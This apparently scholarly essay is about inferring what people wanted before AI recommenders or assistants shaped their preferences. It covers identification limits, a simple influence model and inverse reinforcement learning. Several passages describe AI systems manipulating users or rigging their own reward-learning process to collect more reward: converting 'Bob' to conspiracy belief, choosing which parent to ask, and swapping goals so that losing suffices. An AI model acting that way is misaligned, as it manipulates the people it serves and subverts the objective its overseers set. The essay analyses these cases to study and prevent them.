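# Recovering what a person wanted before an AI system influenced them

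## The problem and the terms it needs

Recommender systems, chatbots and personal assistants infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They also select much of what people see, which can change those preferences. Anyone trying to work out what a person wanted before such a system influenced them therefore has to rely on behaviour that the system helped to produce.

Suppose an assistant has suggested articles to one reader for a year, and nine in ten of the articles the reader now opens are about economics. That record fits two explanations. The reader may have always wanted economics, which the assistant found out, or may have had no particular leaning until a year of economics articles created one.

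Economists have met this problem in settings without AI. People who have been unemployed or had an accident are more likely than others to have the same thing happen again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gave two explanations. Either the experience changed the person's preferences or circumstances, which he called true state dependence, or people already differed in some way that nobody measured. He found evidence of both in his data on married women's employment. Having worked before made women beyond childbearing age more likely to work later, but methods that handled lasting differences between women poorly greatly exaggerated this effect. Both explanations could easily apply to the reader of economics articles too.

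An assistant can also change what people do without changing what they want. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022) distinguishes three cases: the system has learned something about its users, the users have changed, or the system has trained users to act in whatever way serves its objective. In the third case, the reader opens economics articles because they are at the top of the screen, and likes economics no more than before. If the assistant were switched off, this reader would probably drift back to old habits, while a reader with a taste for economics, old or new, would look for it. A year of uninterrupted suggestions gives no chance to observe this difference. The difference may also not last, because a reader who spends a year opening whatever is at the top can come to like it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton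 and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour produces new preferences.

The starting preference matters because satisfaction is a poor guide once a system can shape what satisfies people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. In each round, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer. The first showing scores −100 points because the original Bob hates it, and each later one scores +100 because the converted Bob likes it. Over more than two rounds, the policy with the highest total is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The original Bob would have wanted the system never to do this, so a high score is not evidence of what he first wanted.

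Knowing what a person originally wanted does not settle how much weight it deserves, so a system should not necessarily obey the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if the user was bound to question them later.

### Preferences, exposure and the log

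A preference here means how strongly a person wants one kind of thing over another. Franklin and colleagues define the word more broadly, as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. Their broader definition is useful because habitual wants count as well as considered judgments. Economists usually infer preferences from people's choices ("revealed" preferences), while survey researchers ask people about them directly ("stated" preferences). Choices and survey answers are only evidence of the underlying preference.

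The baseline is what the person wanted before the AI's first output reached them. "Before" can be read in other ways, and choosing among them needs a separate argument, but this reading is enough to state the problem. A more basic worry is that the person may have had no definite preference to recover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences on the spot. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, and their preferences depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options. On this view, asking people what they want also influences their preferences. It is therefore safer to think of a baseline as a disposition to choose or answer in a certain way under stated conditions than as a stored preference. For a reader who had never come across an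 economics article, that disposition may have been weak or vague.

Exposure is an output of the AI that the person sees, such as a recommendation, a suggestion, or an answer. Influence is the change in a preference that exposure causes. If an assistant moves an article up the page and the reader clicks on it, the assistant has affected the reader's behaviour, but this counts as influence only if what the reader wants also changes.

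The log is the record of what the AI showed and what the person then did, but real logs are less complete than that. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited six months of records from a working mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The app logged the articles it recommended each day but did not check whether each one reached the user's screen. Among the 11,440 clicks that Park could compare with a list from the same day, only 11.29% were on an article in that list, against 9.13% expected from the day's pool of recommended articles. Headline sections accounted for 65.4% of the clicks that Park could match to an article, so an analyst who treated the recommendation list as everything the user saw would miss where most of those clicks came from.

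The same app asks new users for their interests when they sign up, but the available table may not show this baseline. Users can edit their interests later, and the table keeps only the current version, which may have been written months after the user joined.

Conversations with assistants have a similar gap. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) point out in *HorizonBench* that real conversations do not record when or why a preference changed, and that one conversation history can fit several different sequences of preferences. Because the true sequence is unknown for real people, they invented users to make a test with known answers. They first generated a sequence of preferences and then produced six months of conversation from it.

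Inferring preferences from a log also requires a choice model, an assumed rule that links what people want to what they choose. One such rule is that the reader opens the article closest to their taste. Another is that the reader opens the top article unless it is dull. The same clicks imply different tastes under these two rules.

Finally, the assistant and the reader form a closed loop, in which the assistant's suggestions depend on what the reader has opened and also affect what the reader opens next. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as two coupled systems, each with an internal state, where the outputs of one are the inputs of the other. The loop is a large part of why the problem is hard. If the suggestions didn't depend on the reader's behaviour, they would work rather like an experiment, but an assistant that follows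 the reader's clicks suggests the most economics to the readers who already open the most economics.

### Identification and estimation

We can fail to learn the baseline because we have too little data or because the data are of a kind that could never determine it. A quantity is identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Estimation concerns how precisely we can learn that value from the data we have. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) describes identification analysis as explaining "what" can be learned from data and statistical inference as explaining "how" to learn it. Identification comes first because, as *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) notes, no estimator of an unidentifiable quantity will converge to its true value as the sample grows.

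Suppose the reader had filled in a short questionnaire the day before the assistant arrived, with some random error in each answer. Three such answers would give a rough estimate of the baseline, and an unlimited number would determine it. But a million clicks from the following year might leave it largely undetermined.

The kind of data matters a great deal in that definition. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows this with a population of users whose starting opinions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A recommender assigns each user one recommendation, drawn at random from the same curve, and repeats it indefinitely. If users have no lasting pull back towards where they began, each ends up holding the opinion recommended to them. The average squared change per person is 2σ², which is substantial. Yet the population's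 opinions follow the same curve as before, so opinion polls of any size, taken before and after, would find no change. Polling the same individuals both times and comparing each person's answers would reveal the shift.

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when every possible set of data has the same probability under both. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) defines a single feature of a model as identifiable if it takes the same value in all equivalent explanations. Recovering a reader's baseline therefore doesn't require recovering everything about the reader. For example, the questionnaire from the day before fixes the starting taste but leaves the assistant's later influence unknown.

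Even when a parameter is identifiable, estimates of it may be imprecise. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports how well choice data recover the parameters of a decision model. Doubling the number of choices of one type cut the error in one parameter by 27.1%, while substituting the same number of choices of a different type brought no clear benefit. Neither result followed from the identification argument.

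### Two worlds with the same log

When two explanations are observationally equivalent but imply different baselines, no method can determine from the observations which baseline is correct. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves this for a system that tries to infer a person's preferred action from an archive of their life, and the same proof applies unchanged to baselines.

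Suppose two worlds give every possible log the same probability, but the baseline is $v_0$ in one and $v_1$ in the other. Take any procedure that receives the log and returns an answer, tossing coins along the way if it likes. Its input has the same distribution in both worlds, so its output does too. Write $Q(v_0)$ for the probability that it answers $v_0$, and $Q(v_1)$ for the probability that it answers $v_1$. These are the procedure's chances of being right in the two worlds. It cannot give both answers at once, so

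$$Q(v_0) + Q(v_1) \le 1,$$

and the smaller of the two is at most 1/2. In at least one of the worlds the procedure is wrong at least half the time.

A longer log of the same kind does not change the bound, because it too has the same distribution in both worlds. Accepting an approximate answer does not help much either. If the two baselines are more than 2ε apart, no answer can be within ε of both, so the same bound applies. With ten indistinguishable worlds and ten different baselines, the worst-case probability of error is at least nine tenths, rather than one half.

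Such pairs of worlds are easy to construct. A small change to one of the urn models Heckman used to explain his distinction gives an exact example. Each morning the assistant offers one article on economics and one on sport, and the reader decides which to open by drawing a ball from a private urn, red for economics and black for sport. In world A, every reader starts with one ball of each colour. After each draw, the reader puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour, so reading about economics increases the reader's taste for it. In world B, reading has no effect on taste. Each reader has a fixed chance of opening the economics article, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across readers.

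In world A the chance of opening economics on the first two mornings is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. In world B it is the average of $p^2$ over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, which is also 1/3. More generally, the probability that a reader opens economics on $k$ of $n$ mornings in a particular order is $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$ in both worlds. A reader who has opened economics on nine mornings in ten for a year began with no leaning in world A and a strong one in world B. No analysis of the logs, for any number of readers, can determine which world they came from.

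The result depends on the exact rule for adding balls, though. In Heckman's version, a red draw adds red balls and a black draw adds nothing. The chance of red can therefore only rise, and the trend is visible in a long enough record. Whether old tastes can be separated from new ones using a log can depend on a detail of how influence works that nobody knows beforehand.

The bound also applies to the worse of the two worlds, not to an average over them. Someone with good reason to think world B is nineteen times as likely as world A can give the answer that is correct in B and expect to be right 95% of the time, but that confidence comes from outside the log. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026), the limit applies to further sampling "under the same protocol", and one can avoid it by changing the protocol. Alpay and Alpay name three things that can distinguish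 the two worlds: reliable statements from the person, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible.

### A small model of taste and influence

A one-line model is enough to make most of these questions precise. Let $x_t$ be the reader's taste in round $t$, on a scale where positive numbers lean towards economics, negative numbers lean towards sport and zero is indifference. Let $u_t$ be the position on the same scale of whatever the assistant shows in that round. Then

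$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t.$$

The next taste equals $a$ times the present taste, plus $b$ times the exposure, plus noise. The number $a$ is persistence, the share of a taste that carries over from one round to the next without exposure. The number $b$ is the strength of influence. The noise $w_t$ covers everything else that changes a person's taste, such as a passing mood or a new job. The baseline $x_0$ is the person's taste when the first suggestion arrives.

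The log contains the exposures $u_t$ and the reader's responses, but not $x_t$, so a choice model has to connect the responses to $x_t$. Lanzetti and colleagues, for instance, assume that users respond better to recommendations closer to their opinions. The assistant's rule for choosing $u_t$ from earlier responses completes the feedback loop. A reader who always wanted economics has a high $x_0$ and may have a $b$ of zero. A reader whom the assistant won over has an $x_0$ near zero and a sizeable $b$. If the suggestions changed only the reader's behaviour, $b$ is zero and their effect belongs in the choice model. Whether these cases can be distinguished from a log depends on how the exposures varied.

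Research on recommender systems often uses models of this family. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), preferences shift towards each recommendation, and a "sensitivity parameter" corresponds to $b$. Dean and colleagues illustrate their framework with a viewer whose attention span halves in each round and recovers with the quality of the video shown, which is the same equation with $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 1. They also cite models in which people tire of what they see and move away from it, which would make $b$ negative. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) adds a recommender that reacts to the user, and its typical runs end with a clear majority of one of the two possible recommendations, much like the case of the reader with the economics articles.

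The equation leaves out a good deal. It represents a person's wants as a single number, whereas Kanwal and Tran would distinguish passing urges, practical goals, identity and values, any of which might change while the others stay the same. It also lets the past act only through the present taste. Lanzetti and colleagues add a constant pull towards the opinion the user started with, and their equation reduces to a noiseless version of this one when that pull is zero. This matters for recovery because, if people do have such a pull, $x_0$ directly affects every later taste. Without it, whatever remains of $x_0$ is multiplied by $a$ in every round.

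## Deciding which earlier preference to recover

Someone who worries about an assistant's influence may want to know the baseline $x_0$, what the reader would want today if the assistant had never existed, or what the reader would say today if the assistant had followed some plainer, fixed policy (a rule for choosing what to show). After a year these three preferences can be quite different, and recovering them requires different data.

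### Three answers for one reader

Take a reader who starts with a mild leaning towards sport, $x_0 = -0.4$. Let each round last a month, with persistence $a = 0.9$ and influence $b = 0.1$. The assistant shows economics, at position 1 on the scale, for twelve months. Halfway through the year the reader takes a job at a bank, which adds 0.05 to the taste for economics in each of the last six months. The model then gives

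$$x_{12} = \underbrace{0.9^{12}(-0.4)}_{-0.11} + \underbrace{0.05\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{5})}_{0.23} + \underbrace{0.1\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{11})}_{0.72} = 0.84.$$

The terms are what remains of the starting taste, the effect of the job, and the effect of the assistant. Removing the last term gives the reader's natural drift, which ends at 0.12. For the fixed policy, suppose the reader had instead seen a front page at position 0.3 that human editors put together for everyone. The last term then shrinks to 0.22, and the reader ends at 0.34.

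| Target | Value | What an analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.4 | One person's taste on one past date |
| Natural drift up to today | 0.12 | The baseline, persistence, and whatever else happened during the year |
| Answer under the default policy | 0.34 | All of the above, plus the strength of influence, what the default would have shown, and how the reader would have answered |

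The baseline is a past fact that somebody could have recorded. Natural drift is how an exposed reader's preferences would have changed without the exposure, so no record of that reader contains it. A comparison group of unexposed people can show how similar readers' preferences change on average, and some researchers use random recommendations as a stand-in for natural drift, but neither shows how this reader's preferences would have changed. The default-policy answer has the same difficulty. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a model that forecasts a user's future preferences does not readily yield what they would have been if another policy had been used from the start, because that also requires an estimate of the user's initial state.

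The two counterfactual targets also depend on decisions that the table doesn't show. If the economics articles persuaded the reader to apply to the bank, the job counts as part of the assistant's effect, and natural drift ends at −0.11 instead of 0.12. The default-policy target can't be computed until someone picks a default. If the default is a front page full of sport, at position −0.5, the reader would have ended at −0.24.

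Restoring the baseline avoids these decisions, but an assistant that returned this reader to −0.4 would erase the job's effect as well as its own.

### Making the target impossible to steer

The case for the default-policy target comes from an incentive problem. A system whose reward depends on preferences it is still learning may get more reward by changing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child will get a reward of 10 after learning to want banking, because it is easy to succeed in, but only 1 after learning to want medicine.

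They define three kinds of learning process:

- A process is *riggable* if the learner's choice of policy changes what it should expect to learn. "What it should expect" means the average of the possible reward functions (rules that score outcomes), weighted by the chance of learning each one.
- It is *unriggable* if that average is the same under every policy.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that actions can reveal it but not alter it.

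Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse can fail.

Which label applies depends on what the child believes about the parents. If the child is certain that the parents would give the same answer, and thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. The child learns which answer the parents would give, and the choice of which parent to ask doesn't affect the result.

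If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whatever the career. The child still asks her, because the remaining reward of 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father, even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice for either career.

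In the remaining case, all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent says "banker" half the time, so the expected reward function is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ whomever the child asks. The process is therefore unriggable, but it is still influenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain that banking is the right career. This world is still possible at that point, so banking must be the right career in it. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" must conclude that medicine is the right career in this world. Both cannot be true, so there was no fact about the right career for the child to discover.

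Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that an agent can benefit from manipulating an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white and white to win if it plays black. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but after the swap the agent only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

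An assistant rewarded for satisfying tastes it infers from clicks is in a similar position to the child who knows that the parents disagree. If a year of reading about either economics or sport would give a reader a taste for that subject, the assistant earns the most reward by creating whichever taste is easier to satisfy.

The remedy is to define the target by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change its goal, which corresponds to serving the baseline. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can change its goal by writing the note itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a note,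 but doing so doesn't change its goal. This last instruction corresponds to natural drift, or to the third target if the default policy is something other than "off".

Formally, let $\mu$ be a possible world, $h$ a complete history of actions and observations, $\rho$ the original learning process and $\pi$ the default policy. The new target is

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

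For each world $\mu$, the formula averages the reward functions that $\rho$ would have learned from the histories that could follow under the default policy. The learner's actual actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can supply evidence about $\mu$ but can't change the averaged reward function for any given $\mu$.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid, where an agent can collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The default policy walks to the mother, so the correct career is whatever she would say. In one test, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking, stayed officially undecided and took the money, which gave it a nominal reward of 4.9 but a true reward of −0.1. The counterfactual agent went for the stethoscope and received 0.9.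 In another test, all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely. The ordinary agent asked the nearer parent, the father, and expected a reward of 5.2, but its true reward was 2.45 because the parents disagree half the time. The counterfactual agent walked farther to the mother and received 5.0.

In the first of these tests, the counterfactual agent knew beforehand what the mother would say, and in the second it could ask her. An assistant that has already spent a year with a reader has neither advantage and must get this knowledge some other way. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), an earlier version of the proposal, uses Bayes' rule to infer the starting state from the history, then runs the default policy forward from that state. When two worlds give the history the same probability, the history doesn't change the odds between them.

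In the urn example, reading about economics creates a reader's taste for it in world A, while in world B the taste was there all along, yet the logs are identical. Without the assistant, a reader who opened economics on nine mornings in ten would have had a 1/2 chance of picking it in world A and about a 9/10 chance in world B. If the two worlds are equally likely, the counterfactual construction gives the average, 0.7, which is wrong in both. An assistant has nothing to gain from pushing that number up or down, so the construction solves the incentive problem, but it doesn't solve the separate problem of identifying what the reader would have wanted.

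This approach also has drawbacks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that an agent of this kind must first learn how its user revises goals, and that seeking this information could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. The agent may also ignore a real change of mind that the user would not have had under the default policy. Suppose the assistant shows our reader an article on gardening, and the reader loves it and asks for more. If the editors' front page never covers gardening, the assistant would ignore the request. That seems a lot to give up for protection against manipulation, and it is a reason to prefer a default under which people still discover new interests.

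### How much authority the earliest self deserves

Carroll and colleagues formally model the disagreement between earlier and later selves. Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts, changes the state of the world and receives a reward at each step. The extension, called the dynamic-reward decision process, adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how they evaluate things, including beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, and the reward for a step, $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, depends on $\theta$ as well as on the action $a$ and the states $s$ and $s'$ before and after it. Earlier and later selves can therefore score the same step in opposite ways, as Bob did with the conspiracy content before and after his conversion.

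They call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every self the person could become. Bob's problem is ambiguous because one of his possible selves wants the content never shown and the other wants it always shown. Someone has to decide which self's evaluation counts, and the obvious way to rule out manipulation is to score every step by the first self's evaluation, $R_{\theta_0}$.

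That rule works well if Bob meets the system before he believes in conspiracies. If he already believes in them, the rule has the system keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later stops believing, the best policy under the rule is to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The baseline and natural drift lead to opposite policies here, because in their example Bob loses his belief as soon as the system stops influencing him.

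The lock-in case is more common than it seems, because "first contact" only marks when a person began using one particular system. If someone switches assistants after a year, the new assistant's baseline includes the old one's influence.

An assistant that serves a person's original preferences may still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and rate each further step of it −10. An assistant that serves Derek's original preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, so it has to change those preferences to satisfy them.

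Natural drift works somewhat better as a baseline. Carroll and colleagues write that calling something influence requires answering "relative to what?", and they choose the path the person's reward function would have taken if the system had done nothing. Scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point on the path avoids holding them to their original preferences. But it forgoes any improvement beyond that path, and it still turns Derek into an unhappy poet. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious accepts a policy only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction passes.

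This analysis assumes that we fully know the person's reward functions and how they change, so better data would not remove the disagreement. Carroll and colleagues also show that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable.

Kanwal and Tran respond by limiting how far a system may move someone, without giving any past self the final say. They compare the policy in use, $\pi$, with a reference policy $\pi_0$, and measure the distance between the average preferences the two would produce at time $t$:

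$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

A system is acceptable by this criterion if the sum of these gaps stays within a budget $B$ and no single gap exceeds a limit $\delta_{\max}$.

For the reader above, with the editors' front page as the reference, the gap after $t$ months is $0.7\,(1 - 0.9^t)$, which is 0.07 after one month, 0.13 after two and 0.50 after twelve. The starting taste and the bank job don't affect the gap, because they contribute equally under both policies. So when both sets of outputs are fixed in advance, we can limit influence in this model by knowing $a$ and $b$, without knowing $x_0$. This no longer works if the assistant follows the reader's clicks, because what it shows then also depends on $x_0$.

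The formulas have two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. With a limit of 0.1, the assistant breaks the rule in the second month even though the gap never grows by more than 0.07 a month. The formulas also compare averages, so they could show no gap for an assistant that was equally likely to push the reader hard towards economics or hard towards sport.

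Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of reference policy, $\pi_0$, open. They suggest minimal intervention for some settings and comparison with a human tutor for an educational system. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences are heading towards harm, as with addiction. Choosing $\pi_0$ is therefore the same difficult decision as choosing the default policy in Armstrong and colleagues' construction.

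### Whether there was a preference to recover

Each target so far requires that the reader had, or would have had, a definite answer. If people construct their preferences on the spot, there may have been no such answer.

In the first experiment of Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), 173 students chose between pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, which would not happen if both answers came from one underlying preference.

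The participants weren't simply indifferent between the bets, because they rated their preferences as strongly when they reversed them as when they did not. When 14 students played for real winnings, they still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, compared with 83% when the winnings were imaginary. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, whereas a choice has no such starting point.

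Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, went further and shifted people's valuations with a number unrelated to the goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. In a later experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, although everyone had just heard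 the noise.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable values, such as prices from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. Their first decision within that range is largely arbitrary, but they remember it and keep later decisions consistent with it, so their behaviour soon looks as if it came from a stable preference.

Consistent choices in a log can seriously mislead an analyst about what a person wanted before the assistant influenced them. A reader with no view on economics might, for no particular reason, open the first economics article the assistant suggests, and then let that choice guide later ones. The next thousand clicks would be consistent, and the analyst would infer a steady taste that did not exist before the first suggestion.

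The objection is weakened by two findings. First, some preferences are more stable than these prices. More than 95% of Ariely and colleagues' students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, even though their prices varied threefold. Second, the anchoring effect may be fragile. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. We might therefore trust the sign of $x_0$, which records whether a reader leans toward economics or sport, more than its exact size.

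The other reason is that a baseline, understood as a disposition, can be a distribution that gives the probability of each answer to a particular question, rather than a single value. Lichtenstein and Slovic's results support this more than they undermine it. A person who reliably chooses the safe bet and just as reliably prices the long shot higher has two stable dispositions, one for each question, but no preference that is independent of the question. Anyone recovering a baseline must therefore decide which question matters and justify that decision separately.

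A distribution can also describe readers who had no settled view. If a reader would have picked economics half the time before using the assistant, and picks it nine times in ten afterwards because of what the assistant showed them, the assistant has influenced that reader even though it replaced no definite preference. Such readers may be common among the people assistants influence most. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

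*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) gives an indication of how wide these distributions are when no AI is trying to influence anyone. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, responses to a repeated comparison changed about 6–20% of the time on average. Responses were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features favoured different patients.

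Evidence that an assistant changed someone's mind has to show more change than those rates would produce. Suppose a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. If asked once before the assistant arrives and once after, they will give two different answers with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, even if their preference hasn't changed. If they depart from their usual answer only 6% of the time, the probability is still 11%.

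Some of the movement was not noise of this kind. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate decision model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the study went on. They may have been tired, or they may have been working out what they think, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle which. The distinction matters for natural drift because a reader should keep a new view they would have worked out without the assistant, but a change caused by fatigue isn't a new view.

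## What choices reveal before any influence is considered

Suppose an analyst can watch the reader choose articles for as long as necessary, before any assistant is introduced and while the reader's tastes stay fixed. The resulting record is about as good as behaviour alone can provide, but it still leaves part of the baseline undetermined. An analyst who has only a log of later choices, which the assistant has influenced, will usually know less.

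### One pattern of behaviour, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goals behind observed behaviour. It treats a person as an agent in a Markov decision process and looks for a reward function that would make the person's policy a good one. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, found that many reward functions usually fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their main theorem. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy $\pi$, and let $P_a$ hold the same probabilities if the person took action $a$ everywhere. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

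$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state by following $\pi$, so the inequality means that departing from the policy for a single step would not increase that total. Every $R$ that satisfies these inequalities fits the behaviour equally well.

A constant reward, such as $R = 0$, always satisfies the conditions for the observed choices to be optimal, because every way of choosing is optimal if every article is worth the same. It fits a reader who opens economics every morning, but it would fit just as well if the same reader opened sport.

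Amin and Singh consider this kind of ambiguity superficial and distinguish it from a more serious kind. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment, because they differ only in their units and zero point. The taste scale for $x_0$ compares economics with sport, so an added constant cancels out, but its unit is still a convention. The serious ambiguity arises when two rewards that differ in more than unit and zero point lead to the same behaviour in the one environment the analyst observed. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that square y is rewarding too, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. If someone moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent may stop at y, which the analyst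 could not have learned from the original maze.

Mistakes make behaviour more informative. A reader who always opens the best article shows only which one is best, while a reader who sometimes opens the second best also shows how close the two are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent of this noisy kind. At each step it receives a reward plus a bonus for varied choices, with weight $\lambda$, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. A larger $\lambda$ means noisier choices. They assume that the analyst knows the policy, $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ follows action $a$ in state $s$. The rewards that fit are then exactly those of the form

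$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The function $v(s)$ is the total value, now and later, of being in state $s$. Behaviour fixes the first term but doesn't restrict $v$, because the formula turns any choice of $v$ into a reward that produces the observed behaviour. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find. The five choice probabilities in each state must sum to one, so behaviour supplies only 40 independent numbers, and one value of $v$ per state remains free.

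People read partly for what the reading leads to, so their choices alone don't show how much they enjoy it. Say a reader opens economics instead of sport on 73% of mornings, which is a log-odds of 1, and let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The reader may enjoy economics one unit more than sport. Or the reader may enjoy both equally, but reading economics makes the next day's conversation at work go better, an improvement worth 1.11 units, or one unit after discounting by a day. The choices are identical in both cases. If the improvement is worth 2.22 units, the reader enjoys economics one unit less than sport and still opens it on 73% of mornings.

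So we can't tell even whether the reader's enjoyment is positive or negative, but the disposition to choose economics is 73% under all three explanations. A long enough record can therefore determine a baseline defined as a disposition to choose under stated conditions, but not one that also includes the reasons for choosing.

### Observing the same tastes in a second environment

The reader's reasons start to matter when conditions change, and the change can also reveal them. Suppose the same reader hardly thinks ahead for a while, with $\gamma = 0.25$. If they enjoy economics for its own sake, they still open it on 73% of mornings. If they enjoy both subjects equally and care about the conversation, the log-odds fall to 0.25 × 1.11 = 0.28, and the share falls to 57%.

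Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider two sets of behaviour that come from the same reward function but from different discount factors ($\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$) or different transition probabilities ($T$ and $\tilde T$). The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

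can hold only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Otherwise, an analyst could add $w$ to one value function and $\tilde w$ to the other and get a different reward that still fits both sets of behaviour. When the condition holds, the two sets together determine the reward up to an added constant. It usually does hold if different actions have sufficiently varied consequences. In problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, a change of discount factor is always enough.

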